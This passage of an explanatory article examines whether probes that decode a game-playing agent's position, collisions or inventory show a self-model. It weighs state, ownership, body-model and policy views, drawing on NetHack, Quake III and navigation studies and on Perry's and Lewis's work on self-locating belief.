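# Whether an agent's decodable body and inventory states amount to a self-model

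## What a probe reads from an agent, and what a self-model might contain

In artificial intelligence, a self-model is a system's internal representation of itself, as distinct from its representation of the things around it. Researchers agree on little else about the term. Some apply it to a game-playing program whose internal numbers encode its character's position, while others reserve it for a system that represents its own abilities, habits of action or past. The disagreement matters in practice because researchers can now look for such representations directly. They record the numbers a neural network computes while it plays, then train a second, much smaller program to predict from those numbers where the character is or what it carries. The predictions are often correct, but people disagree about whether this shows that the network has a self-model or only that it tracks its character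 as one more object in its world.

### The agent and its environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step, the environment, such as a video game, sends the agent an observation and a number called the reward. The agent returns an action, the environment changes, and the next observation arrives. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s.

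In most current agents, a neural network computes the policy. The network receives the observation as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into another list, and the last list gives the probabilities of the actions. The numbers in between are the activations. The network computes new activations at every step using its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward.

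One observation rarely contains everything the agent needs, so many agents also have a memory. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers h from each step to the next and updates it with each new observation o_t: h_t = u(h_{t−1}, o_t), where u is a learned function. Some designs also feed in the agent's last action. Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Probing for consciousness in machines*, trained recurrent agents in 15-by-15-square rooms from the dungeon game NetHack. In their later experiments, the agent received only a 5-by-5 or 3-by-3 patch of squares centred on its own character, and its memory was two lists of 512 numbers.

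The standard account treats the character's body as part of the environment, not the agent. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places outside the agent anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors therefore belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton. So does the computation of reward, even when it takes place inside the physical body. In one example, a robot that collects empty cans must choose between searching, waiting and going back to recharge. The environment's entire state in this problem is whether the robot's battery is high or low, which is a fact about the robot's own body. Searching can reduce a high battery to low or drain a low one completely, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

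An agent that plays well from partial observations has to keep track of the environment's state, which by convention includes the agent's body as well as the doors and monsters. So a network that has learned only to model its environment can be expected to carry information about the agent's position, health and possessions. Finding that information does not show that the network treats the body any differently from a door.

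The convention doesn't show the reverse either. Sutton and Barto describe the agent-environment boundary as "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge", and they let designers draw it in different places for different purposes. The convention is a way of setting up learning problems and doesn't settle what a self is.

### Probes, and what counts as success

A probe is a small classifier that an outside investigator trains to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, give the usual form:

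ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, ŷ is the predicted label, W is a table of weights, and b is a list of offsets. The investigator fits W and b to examples. The function g turns the scores into a prediction. When the labels are categories, g is usually the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities. For a quantity such as a distance, g leaves the score unchanged. Suppose the probe predicts which of 15 columns the character stands in, and h has 512 numbers. Then W has 15 rows of 512 weights, or 7,680 in all. Each row yields a score for one column, and the probe predicts the column with the highest score.

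The agent learns nothing during probing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a procedure in which the original network is trained first, and the probe is then trained on a separate dataset that pairs the network's activations with true labels. Immertreu and colleagues let each trained agent play and recorded its activations and true coordinates 230,000 times. They fitted the probes on 200,000 of these samples and kept 30,000 for testing, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can partly memorise its training examples.

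Probe results also depend on how the samples are split between training and testing. Consecutive steps of play produce nearly the same activations, so a random split puts close copies of the test samples into the training set. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents that forage for food and water in a simulated landscape. They trained their probes on the first 75% of each episode (one complete run of the game) and tested them on the last 25%. This keeps most near-copies of the test samples out of the training set, but the training data still includes every test landscape.

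A probe of the form above is linear, so it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. A non-linear probe has further layers and can pick out combinations of activations. Immertreu and colleagues tried both. In one room, with the 5-by-5 patch, a linear probe reached 29.9% accuracy and a three-layer probe reached 37.4%. The gain is hard to interpret because the network may store position in a form that only the larger probe can decode, or the larger probe may be partly computing the character's location itself. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works.

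None of these percentages means much without a chance level, the accuracy a probe could reach with no information from the activations. On a grid of 15 by 15 squares, a blind guess at one coordinate is right with probability 1/15, about 6.7%. A blind guess at the exact square is right with probability 1/225, about 0.44%. The distinction can change the reading of a result completely. One of Immertreu and colleagues' agents without memory gave probe accuracies of at most 8.8%. That is barely above guessing if the figure refers to single coordinates, and about twenty times better than guessing if it refers to whole squares. (Their probes gave scores for positions along both axes, which fits the single-coordinate reading better.)

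Assuming that every label is equally likely also sets the baseline too low for most games. If a character spends a fifth of its time in the column with the exit, a probe that always predicts that column scores 20%. The baselines that Belinkov lists as used by investigators therefore include always predicting the most common label. They also include a probe trained on a randomised version of the network, because even random features carry a good deal of information about the input. When the label is a quantity, the baseline must be measured by error rather than accuracy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used probes to estimate how far the agent had been from its present position some steps earlier, or would be some steps later, and compared the error with that of a baseline built from average displacements.

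A fact is decodable when a probe predicts it better than a suitable baseline. Decodability shows that the information is present, but other experiments are needed to tell whether the agent uses it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the probe is the human investigator's tool and not part of the agent. The investigator chose the question and supplied the labels.

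### A key, a door and seven questions

In an invented game, a wall with a locked door divides a room of 15 by 15 squares. A key lies on the near side and the goal on the far side. The agent can move its figure one square north, south, east or west, pick up the key, or open the door. It observes only the 5-by-5 patch of squares around the figure. Once the figure picks up the key, the key disappears from the floor and isn't shown anywhere else in the observation.

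The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a real test environment, sets the same task and gives the agent a 7 by 7 view, the direction it faces and a line of text stating the mission. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses a version in which the observation includes whether the agent has collected the key. When the observation already contains the answer, a successful probe may only be reading the input back. The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues also receive their health, hunger and inventory in each observation, but the network has to infer their position in the landscape. In the invented game, an agent crossing open floor has to retain information from earlier steps about whether it has the key.

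A second version of the game shows the agent the whole room from above and adds another figure that looks just like the agent but wanders at random. An investigator could ask at least seven questions about an agent that plays these games.

| Question | A possible answer | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Where is its body? | Row 4, column 11 | The game's current state |
| Does it hold the key? | Yes | The game's current state |
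| Which figure does it control? | The one on the left | The link between its actions and the figures |
| How do its moves change what it sees? | A step east brings a new column of squares into view | The rules of the game |
| What would it do elsewhere? | With two keys in the room, it would fetch the nearer one | The network's weights |
| What training produced it? | Ten million steps of play, with reward only at the goal | The record of its training |
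| What can it not do? | Find a door in the north wall, where training never put one | Its weights and the task together |

The body's position and possession of the key are ordinary entries in the game's state. With the layout fixed, a saved copy of the one-figure game needs to store only the figure's square, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open, for at most 225 × 2 × 2 = 900 combinations. Nothing in that record distinguishes the entries about the body from the entry about the door. The program that runs the game can print all of them at every step, so the investigator doesn't have to label the data by hand.

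A saved copy of the two-figure game contains two positions, and a network could encode both perfectly without encoding which figure the agent controls, that is, which one moves when the agent outputs "east". Control depends on a connection between the agent's output and one of the figures, which becomes apparent over time as one figure follows the actions and the other does not. If the game reassigned the figures at the start of each round, the program would have to store the assignment and a probe could look for it, but the assignment would still not be a property of either figure alone. The problem hardly arises in the one-figure game, because the agent's figure is always in the middle of the patch. Robots with cameras face the same problem. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) first identifies which of several visible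 bodies is its own, by matching its joint readings against what it sees, and only then learns that body's shape.

An agent's moves change what it sees according to conditional rules, such as what comes into view if it steps east from its current position. These rules are part of p(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and no single state contains them. A network can also exploit a regularity like this without holding it in a form that a probe can read. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) built a small recurrent network whose actions altered one channel of a signal it was learning to predict. The network's predictions compensated for its own actions, but in the 50 steps after a burst of action had ended, a linear probe detected only 12.3% of the time that the network had recently been acting.

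What the agent would do in other situations is a fact about its policy, which lies on the agent's side of Sutton and Barto's agent-environment boundary, and no saved game includes it. The agent doesn't need this information to play, because its weights produce an action for whatever situation it is in. It can therefore have a policy without representing it. The probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) are a borderline case. They read out the path an agent is about to follow in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which is information about the agent's own future behavior, but only in the puzzle it currently faces.

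Even a complete description of an agent's policy is not enough to infer how the agent was trained, because an agent that learned from reward and one that learned by copying an expert could end up choosing the same action in every situation. Identifying what an agent cannot do also requires comparing what its policy does with what the task demands.

Probing is also poorly suited to facts of this sort. A probe learns from variation in its labels, but the answer to "what training produced it?" is the same at every step an agent plays. A probe fitted to one agent's activations would score 100% by always giving that answer, and chance level would also be 100%. To learn anything, the investigator would have to compare agents with different histories. Position changes constantly, so it suits probes well, which may partly explain why so much of the evidence concerns position.

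### How much the term covers

Published work uses "self-model" for different parts of the table, and sometimes for things that are not in it. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers describes self-models as representations of one's own mental states, and no row about bodies or keys would fit that description. A contributor to the dialogue *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* describes a theory by Graziano and Webb in which the self-model includes both low-level bodily aspects and high-level autobiographical ones. The broadest of these self-models, in the engineering proposal *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), has eleven components, including identity, goals, estimates of competence, the limits of the agent's knowledge, its available tools and its developmental history. A position on a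 grid would fit under only one component, the current task and operational state.

That proposal concerns a record that designers build in and can read directly. *Marti-5* (2025), which also describes a design with an explicit self-model, contrasts this with ordinary deep networks, where any counterpart would be distributed across activations and extremely hard to identify. Probing is an attempt to find such a counterpart in those activations.

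The dispute is over how much a representation must cover to count as a self-model. Immertreu and colleagues probed only for position and concluded that their agents had formed rudimentary world models and self-models, though they left firmly separating the two to later work. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) accepts that position was decodable but denies that this yet shows a full self-model. There are four views of what a self-model requires. On the state view, a decodable position or inventory is already a basic self-model. The ownership view also requires a self-tag, something in the agent that marks a represented body as the one its own actions move. On the body-model view, a self-model is a lasting model of the body and of what actions do to it. On the policy view, it must represent how the agent itself acts. The choice among these views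 also affects whether results from game-playing agents bear on situational awareness, which is a system's usable knowledge of its circumstances and of the fact that it is a trained AI.

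## The view that a decodable position or inventory is already a basic self-model

The state view has the weakest criterion of the four, since it treats any decodable fact about an agent's body or possessions as a self-model, though a very small one.

The best argument for this view concerns an agent that cannot see its own body. Suppose the lights go out in the room with the key and the door, and the agent gets no observations for the next twenty steps. Unless it has memorised one fixed route, it has to choose moves that suit its figure's current square, which its input does not show. So some of its activations must vary with the figure's position and change correctly every time the figure moves. A submarine's navigation computer similarly estimates the vessel's position from speed and heading, and few people would object to calling that estimate a model of where the submarine is. Because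 the body here is the agent's own, defenders of the state view see no reason not to call these activations a self-model.

Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) came close to creating this situation in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*. They used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key". They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action in a million successful runs by a scripted player. A "blindfolded" version received the instruction, the opening layout and the actions so far, but not the layouts in between. For half of the training examples, they also supplied the final layout, because the network otherwise had too little information to make sense of the instructions. They then used a two-layer probe to predict which of 36 squares the agent occupied.

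The probe was right 99.5% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 10.2% of the time on an untrained copy of the network with random weights, and assuming that the figure had never moved gave 7.4%. A sufficiently powerful probe could have computed the figure's square itself from the opening layout and the list of actions, but the low score on the untrained copy makes that unlikely. The blindfolded network was also competitive at the task with a network that saw every layout, though it fell behind in a harder version with four rooms.

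The rest of the room was harder to decode from the same activations. Probes for the type of object on each square scored 64.4 on a precision measure that corrects for how common each type is, while assuming that the opening layout had not changed scored 82.2. The experiment can't show whether the network concentrated on its own body, as a defender of the state view could argue, or on whatever moves, because its body is almost the only thing in that room that moves.

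### Damasio's layers

The other argument for the state view is that richer kinds of self may grow out of simple body states. It comes mainly from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose theory of consciousness has three layers. The protoself is the brain's representation of the state of the body. Core consciousness represents the self, the world and the relations between them. Extended consciousness adds memory, language and planning, which support an autobiographical self.

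In this theory, an emotion is an unconscious reaction to a stimulus, and a feeling is the brain's representation of that reaction. When a hand touches a hot pan, for instance, the arm jerks back and the heart speeds up. The brain represents these changes, which alters the protoself, and also represents the pan. Together these representations produce a brief core self, a sense that the perception belongs to somebody.

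Immertreu and colleagues apply this scheme to computer games. The character is the agent's body, changes in its hit points, resources or score correspond to emotions, and rewards correspond to good and bad emotions. On this reading, a network that represents its character's condition has something like the scheme's bottom layer, and the remaining question is how much it has developed beyond that layer.

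Damasio's theory supports the state view less than this suggests. According to *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?*, which applies the theory to AI, the protoself reacts to stimuli like an automaton and cannot recognise itself. The ability to recognise itself in its own picture of the world comes only with core consciousness. If a self-model requires that kind of recognition, a bare record of the body's state is not one.

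Position is also a poor example of a body state in Damasio's sense. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* traces consciousness back to feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain, which reflect how well the organism is doing. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* separates such feelings from perception, and groups perception of one's own movements with perception of the outside world. Damasio's most basic bodily feelings, as *The self and conscious experience* quotes him, indicate that the body exists "independently of any object with which it interacts", whereas a grid position is defined only relative to the room. Health or hunger would fit the protoself much better than either the character's position or a key in its inventory.

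### Probing for position in MiniHack rooms

Immertreu and colleagues nevertheless probed for the agent's position. They built their rooms with MiniHack, a toolkit for making small NetHack levels. The agent started on a random square and had up to 300 steps to reach a staircase, earning 1 point for reaching it and losing 0.001 for every step. One room was plain, another contained three monsters, and a third had 15 invisible traps that teleport the agent to a random free square. The "ultimate" room was unlit and had both monsters and traps.

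The team trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. For each action in a batch of recorded play, PPO estimates the advantage Â, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. It then adjusts the network's weights to increase the average of

min(r·Â, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â)

Here r is the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function limits r to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε, which removes the incentive to change the policy much in one update. Neither this formula nor the reward refers to the agent's coordinates. If a probe can decode them, the network encodes them as a by-product of learning to reach the stairs.

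The agents in the first experiment had no memory and saw both the whole map and a 9-by-9 patch around their figure. Linear probes predicted the two coordinates separately, according to the published captions. In the trap room they reached at most 8.8%, against 6.7% for guessing, and in the ultimate room they reached 35.1%.

The low probe score in the trap room is odd, because the map in the agent's input showed exactly where its character stood. The network's first layer has 26,544 outputs, or 16 for each of 1,659 map squares, so the position was probably still there in a form that the linear probe missed. In the unlit room, the map shows only what the agent has already explored, which may have made the character easier to locate. A low probe score is weak evidence that information is missing. A high score would have meant little here either, since the probe might only have been recovering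 what was already in the input, as the team recognised.

For the next two experiments they therefore added the memory and removed the map, leaving the agents only the 5-by-5 patch and then the 3-by-3 one. They also excluded every position close enough to the edge for a wall to be in view. That left 11 possible values for each coordinate with the larger patch and 13 with the smaller one. Bare floor looks the same everywhere, so information about position had to come from memory. The table gives the accuracy of non-linear probes on the cell state, one of the memory's two lists of numbers.

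| Room | 5-by-5 view (chance 9.1%) | 3-by-3 view (chance 7.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.4% | 59.7% |
| Three monsters | 67.4% | 54.7% |
| Fifteen traps | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| Ultimate | 30.4% | 30.4% |

All eight scores are well above guessing, but the pattern is hard to interpret. Narrowing the view lowered accuracy in the monster and trap rooms and raised it sharply in the plain one. Each score comes from an agent trained in its own room with its own view, so the agents may have walked in different places. The ten runs behind each score retrained only the probe, so their small spread doesn't show whether a second agent would score the same. After a teleport, even a perfect tracker cannot determine its position until it finds a landmark. Immertreu and colleagues point out that lower accuracy might therefore go with a better internal model.

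They report neither of the two baselines that would help most, an untrained network and a guess based on how often the agent stood in each place. The stated chance levels assume that an agent visits every row and column equally often, but a searching agent has good reason not to, because with a 5-by-5 view it can inspect the whole room in three passes, along rows 3, 8 and 13. If an agent searched like that, guessing the same one of those rows every time would be right about a third of the time. With 9.1% accuracy on the column, the average accuracy for the two coordinates would be about 21%, more than twice the stated chance level.

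Habitual routes could also matter because the network's only input was the patch, which didn't include its last action. On bare floor, the network could keep count of its steps only as far as its choices were predictable from its memory.

An untrained network would show how much of the score came from learning. Yun and colleagues got 10.2% from a network with random weights, where uniform guessing would give 2.8%. The MiniHack agents probably did carry some record of where they were, since a guess based on how often they visited each position would reach 67.4% only if their route were very lopsided. But without these baselines, nobody can say how good that record was or how much of it training produced.

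The paper's abstract claims both a world model and a self-model, but its discussion leaves separating the two to later work. The paper's definitions favor the more cautious reading. It defines a world model as something that processes perceptions of the outside, and a self-model as something that processes perceptions of the agent's internal state. The team had removed the part of the network that reads NetHack's status line, which shows information such as hit points, so the agents had no internal state to perceive. The decoded positions are therefore evidence of a world model under these definitions.

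Immertreu and colleagues give a reason to speak of a self-model as well as a world model. They locate the self-model in the memory's record of the agent's internal states over time. But the probes read position from that same memory, so the results cannot distinguish a self-model from a world model. The team suggests next feeding variables such as hit points into the network and rewarding the agent for changes in them, which would test the protoself idea much better. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* describes the findings as relevant to world modeling and "possibly to self-location", which seems about right.

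### Flags and floor plans

Researchers were decoding body and inventory states from game agents well before anyone linked the results to Damasio. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Each agent saw only the pixels of its first-person view.

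The team wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each at five points in time, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later. This made 200 features, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" The team counted an agent as having "knowledge" of a feature if logistic regression, a linear probe for yes-or-no questions, could predict it accurately from the agent's recurrent activations. They fitted the probes to 4.5 million game situations and tested them on separate episodes. They also probed an untrained network as a control, which the MiniHack study did not do.

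The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment, so guessing would score 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying loose scored 91% on the main agent, against 70% on a simpler agent trained only against itself. The main agent's knowledge about its own base appeared early in training, before its knowledge about its teammate's situation.

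On the state view, the flag in "Do I have the flag?" is a textbook case of a decodable possession. But the game displays each player's flag status on the screen, and Jaderberg and colleagues found that the agent's estimate of its future reward was sensitive to this information. A probe for the flag may therefore be detecting something the agent has just read, whereas the key in the invented game disappears from view.

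The researchers also chose the word "I" in these questions. They found a single neuron that was active if and only if the agent's teammate held the flag, so the network encoded another player's possession at least as distinctly as one would expect it to encode the agent's own. The 2018 paper refers to knowledge about the game and does not claim a self-model, and its definition of knowledge applies equally well to facts about anyone.

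The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) got much less information from their input. They moved through digital copies of real houses without vision. At each step, an agent received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to where it had started. They reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in unfamiliar houses, while agents without memory almost always failed.

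The agents received their current position as input, so there was no point in probing for it. Wijmans and colleagues probed for collisions instead. The agents had no contact sensor and could detect a collision only from a forward move that was shorter than usual. A linear probe identified collisions with 98% accuracy on held-out data, and a probe using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing. Always giving the more common answer could score above 50%, but it would reach 96% only if nearly every move had the same outcome. This is probably the clearest example of a decodable body state in the literature, because the network had to construct it from other signals.

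The memory also contained information about the houses. A separate network, trained to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, produced plans that overlapped the true ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained agent. (The measure divides the area that two plans share by the total area they cover, so errors lower it sharply.) The team then copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and sent it on the same journey. The first agent's routes had scored 62.9% for efficiency, and the second agent's scored 85.0%. Second agents that started from a blank memory or an untrained network's memory are a fairer comparison, and they scored about 13 points lower than the one with the copied memory. The copied memory helped just as much on the way back.

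Since a second agent could use the first agent's memory this well in both directions, the memory must be largely about the house. Its record of the first agent's route was also imperfect, since probes for past positions made larger errors on detours. A floor plan and a record of collisions could both be decoded from the same activations. Proponents of the state view would count only the collisions toward a self-model, but they need a principle for separating collisions from the rest, because a collision is as much a fact about the wall as about the agent.

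### A "self-aware" reward

A recent paper takes the vocabulary further still. In Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, the subtitle promises "A Self-Aware Reward Model". The agent lives on a grid of 7 by 7 squares and earns a reward whenever it is on the square with food. It also computes a "happiness" score from its reward, its expectations or a comparison with some target level. From this it infers whether it is in "pain", and the learning algorithm then uses

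well-being = happiness − w·P(pain)

where w is a fixed weight and P(pain) is the estimated probability that the agent is in pain.

The estimate comes from a two-state model that uses numbers from earlier work on human pain. At each step, the agent receives a "noxious" signal if its happiness is below zero and a "harmless" one otherwise. In the "normal" version, a noxious signal has a probability of 0.8 when the agent is in pain and 0.1 when it isn't. The estimated probability of pain starts at 22%. One noxious signal raises it to about 70%, and a harmless one at the next step lowers it to about 8%.

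In another version, with "chronic pain", a noxious signal has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain. The signals therefore carry no information about pain, and P(pain) stays at about 78%. Yet this version often performed best. In one test, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step life, and Petrowski and Gašić compared the best settings they found for each design. Among agents whose happiness was only the food reward, those without a pain term spent an average of 1,587 steps on the food, compared with 3,102 for the normal version and 4,143 for the chronic version.

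Petrowski and Gašić acknowledge that the chronic version approximates a constant deduction. Such a deduction can make every action the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which encourages exploration. This helps when food moves, but it doesn't require the agent to represent anything about itself. The state view can at least explain why the label is wrong here, since a number that never changes carries no information about the agent's condition. The normal version passes the test, and because it concerns pain, it is closer to Damasio's protoself than a grid position is. But it is still only a running summary of recent rewards, and many people will find it strange to call that "self-aware".

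### What the view explains and what it leaves undecided

The state view explains well why these representations appear. Training produced them because the tasks were hard to do without the information they carry, although nobody rewarded the MiniHack agents for encoding their coordinates or the blind agents for registering collisions. The view also makes a vague question testable, and it allows for degrees, since agents can differ in how many body states they track and for how long. If richer self-models develop from simpler ones, these representations are a sensible place to look for their beginnings.

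The state view doesn't explain what makes a decodable position or inventory a model of a self. Immertreu and colleagues probed for the agent's position but not for the monsters'. If a probe located the monsters just as accurately, then under the state view one result would count as a self-model and the other as a world model only because the investigator knows which figure is the agent. A defender could reasonably reply that the agent's own actions move one figure and not the others. But the agent would need a self-tag to register that difference, and a self-tag is more than a decodable position.

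The view also has trouble setting a minimum for what counts as a self-model. A saved game file contains the character's position and inventory, but few people would say the file has a self-model. The obvious remedy is to count only information that the agent uses to choose its actions, but a probe's high accuracy does not show that the agent uses the information.

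## The view that a represented body must be marked as the agent's own

Proponents of the ownership view accept that an agent can represent its body's position, but ask what makes that body the agent's own. The argument for requiring a self-tag, a mark of ownership on the represented body, comes from philosophers who were writing about people.

John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) opens with a story set in a supermarket. Perry was following a trail of sugar around a tall counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but Perry never caught up with anyone. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

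Perry had believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. He stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He argues that no description can replace the "I" in this explanation of why he stopped. The belief that John Perry is making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. In a variation, he sees his own reflection in mirrors and takes it for somebody else. He can then point at the messy shopper and say truly that *he* is making a mess, but he has no reason to look in his own cart.

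David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) takes the argument further with two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are looking from. He concludes that they lack something other than facts about the world, namely the ability to ascribe the right property to themselves, such as living on the tallest mountain.

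An agent that sees the two-figure game from above is in much the same position as the gods, but it can find out which figure is its own by pressing a key and seeing which one moves.

### Acting without a symbol for oneself

Perry also supplied the best reply to this argument. In *Thought without Representation* (1986), he imagines a place called Z-land, whose inhabitants never travel or hear from anywhere else. When a Z-lander sees rain, he says "It is raining" and fetches an umbrella. His remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but no part of the remark or the thought behind it stands for Z-land. It doesn't need to, because the rain he sees always falls where he would get wet. In Perry's terms, the thought *concerns* Z-land without being *about* it. The Z-landers would need a name for their home only once they started dealing with other places.

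Perry thinks much of our thought about ourselves works the same way. Someone reaching for a cup has to know its distance and direction from their own body. They needn't represent that body as the starting point, because the eyes that locate the cup and the arm that reaches for it always belong to the same person.

Many game-playing agents are in the Z-landers' position. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes a coin-collecting game in which each learning agent saw an 88-by-88-pixel image that extended five squares in every direction from its own figure. Such views help reinforcement learning agents generalise. Human players in pilot tests found the shifting picture confusing, so the researchers gave them a fixed view of the room in which their figure moved. The humans therefore had to keep track of which figure was theirs, whereas each agent's own figure was always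 in the same place in its image.

An agent with a centred view can choose the action "left" from "coin, two squares to the left", and adding "of me" would change nothing. So the lack of a self-tag is no defect in such an agent, but the same reasoning weakens the claim that the agent has a self-model. The positions that Immertreu and colleagues decoded from their MiniHack agents may concern the agent just as the weather reports concern Z-land, without any part of the network representing whose positions they are.

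A defender of the state view can argue that the position needs no marking because it could not be anyone else's, but this works only while the agent has a single source of information about its body. If it also received a plan of the room showing four identical dots, it would have to work out which dot corresponded to the centre of its own view. People face this problem too. In *Reverse-engineering the Self*, a set of slides on work by the philosopher L. A. Paul and colleagues, Zhou (2023) points out that somebody unfamiliar with maps may struggle to see that the dot on a map shows where they are.

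Even human players can see through a first-person camera without feeling that they are the ones acting. In *Experiencing something as happening to you*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) reports that he can feel that a character is acting even in a virtual-reality game, whereas in a cartoonish tennis game seen from outside he feels that he is acting himself. This is one player's impression, and a feeling of agency may be quite different from a self-tag, but it is a reason not to assume that the camera's position supplies the tag.

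### Four figures and a key

Suppose a player looks down on a room with four identical figures. One always moves in the direction the player presses. The other three are decoys that move north, south, east or west at random, so each matches the pressed key with probability 1/4. Before the first press, each figure has a 1/4 chance of being the player's.

Say the player watches one figure and ignores the rest. If the figure is the player's, it is certain to match. After k matches in a row, Bayes' rule gives

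P(mine | k matches) = (1/4) / [1/4 + (3/4)(1/4)^k] = 4^k / (4^k + 3)

A player who watches all four figures does better, because a single mismatch rules a figure out. After one press there is a (3/4)³ = 27/64 chance, about 42%, that all three decoys have gone the wrong way and the player knows the answer. Otherwise the player has to guess among the remaining figures.

| Key presses | Watching one figure that has matched every time: chance that it is the player's | Watching all four: chance that the best guess is right |
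|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 (25%) | 25% |
| 1 | 4/7 (57%) | 68% |
| 2 | 16/19 (84%) | 91% |
| 3 | 64/67 (96%) | 98% |

The positions of all four figures are always visible. Position probes could score 100% on all four both before the first press and after the third, so no one could tell from the scores that the player had found its own figure in between.

The calculation is a small case of a general method. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts on incomplete information. The agent keeps a probability b(s) for each possible state s, and after taking action a and observing o it updates them:

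b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

A designer could include "which figure is mine" in the state s, but it would then be one more entry alongside the doors and keys. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* objects that these models, as people ordinarily interpret them, don't explicitly represent an agent solving a problem from its own perspective, and proposes an extended version, the ePOMDP. Zhou describes its state as having a world part, which records where the objects are, and an agent part, which records where "I" am. In the four-figure game, the world part would hold four positions and the agent part would pick out one of them. A further level of the model chooses which problem the agent takes itself to be solving. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* reports that, in two sets of "centering games", this design explained features of people's play that other models missed,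 especially the difficulty of searching through possible ways to represent a problem.

### Self-finding in people and machines

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues define a minimal self as a representation of one's body at a particular place and time, together with a tag that identifies that body as the agent taking the actions. They call working out where to put the tag "self-orienting". Paul, a member of the team, calls a version of this task "the avatar problem" in *The computational self*, and suggests that people centre themselves on their bodies in the real world much as players do on a character in a game.

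*Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) tested the idea with simple video games in which any of several figures could be the player's own. Players had to find out which one was theirs to play well. The 124 human players were nearly optimal at this. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, although they can master much more complicated games.

The way these algorithms learn helps explain the failure. They store most of what they learn in a network's weights, which change slowly over many rounds. If the player controls a different figure from round to round, any answer stored in the weights about which figure that is soon becomes wrong. The network has to hold the answer in its memory instead, and training has to teach it, through reward alone, to spend its first few moves finding out. If the figures look identical, an agent that sees one picture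 at a time and has no memory cannot solve the problem. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary training often fails to produce a self-tag, but it doesn't show that a neural network can't have one.

Language models have done better, though not consistently. *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* tested several OpenAI models in a grid world without telling them which entity they controlled. Humans solve the task by first identifying their figure and then walking it to the goal. GPT-4o played almost optimally. o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, lacked the ability, but o3, another reasoning model, had it. The paper attributes o3's success to more advanced training methods, such as ones that teach a model to backtrack, but other differences between the models may explain it. The o4-mini result does show that a model can reason before each move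 and still fail to identify the entity it controls.

The evidence on more recent models is indirect, because it comes from a harder task. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, tested eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on games whose objects were named only by colour. The models saw each object's colour and position, along with the score and inventory, and had to discover the rules by playing.

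The best of the eight solved 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for the human participants and 28% for a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The deep learning agents also needed orders of magnitude more experience. Botos and colleagues were studying how players learn whole games, so these scores reflect much more than whether a player can find its own figure. A model that wins regularly has presumably found its figure, but one that loses may have found it and misunderstood the rules.

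### When the prompt supplies the tag

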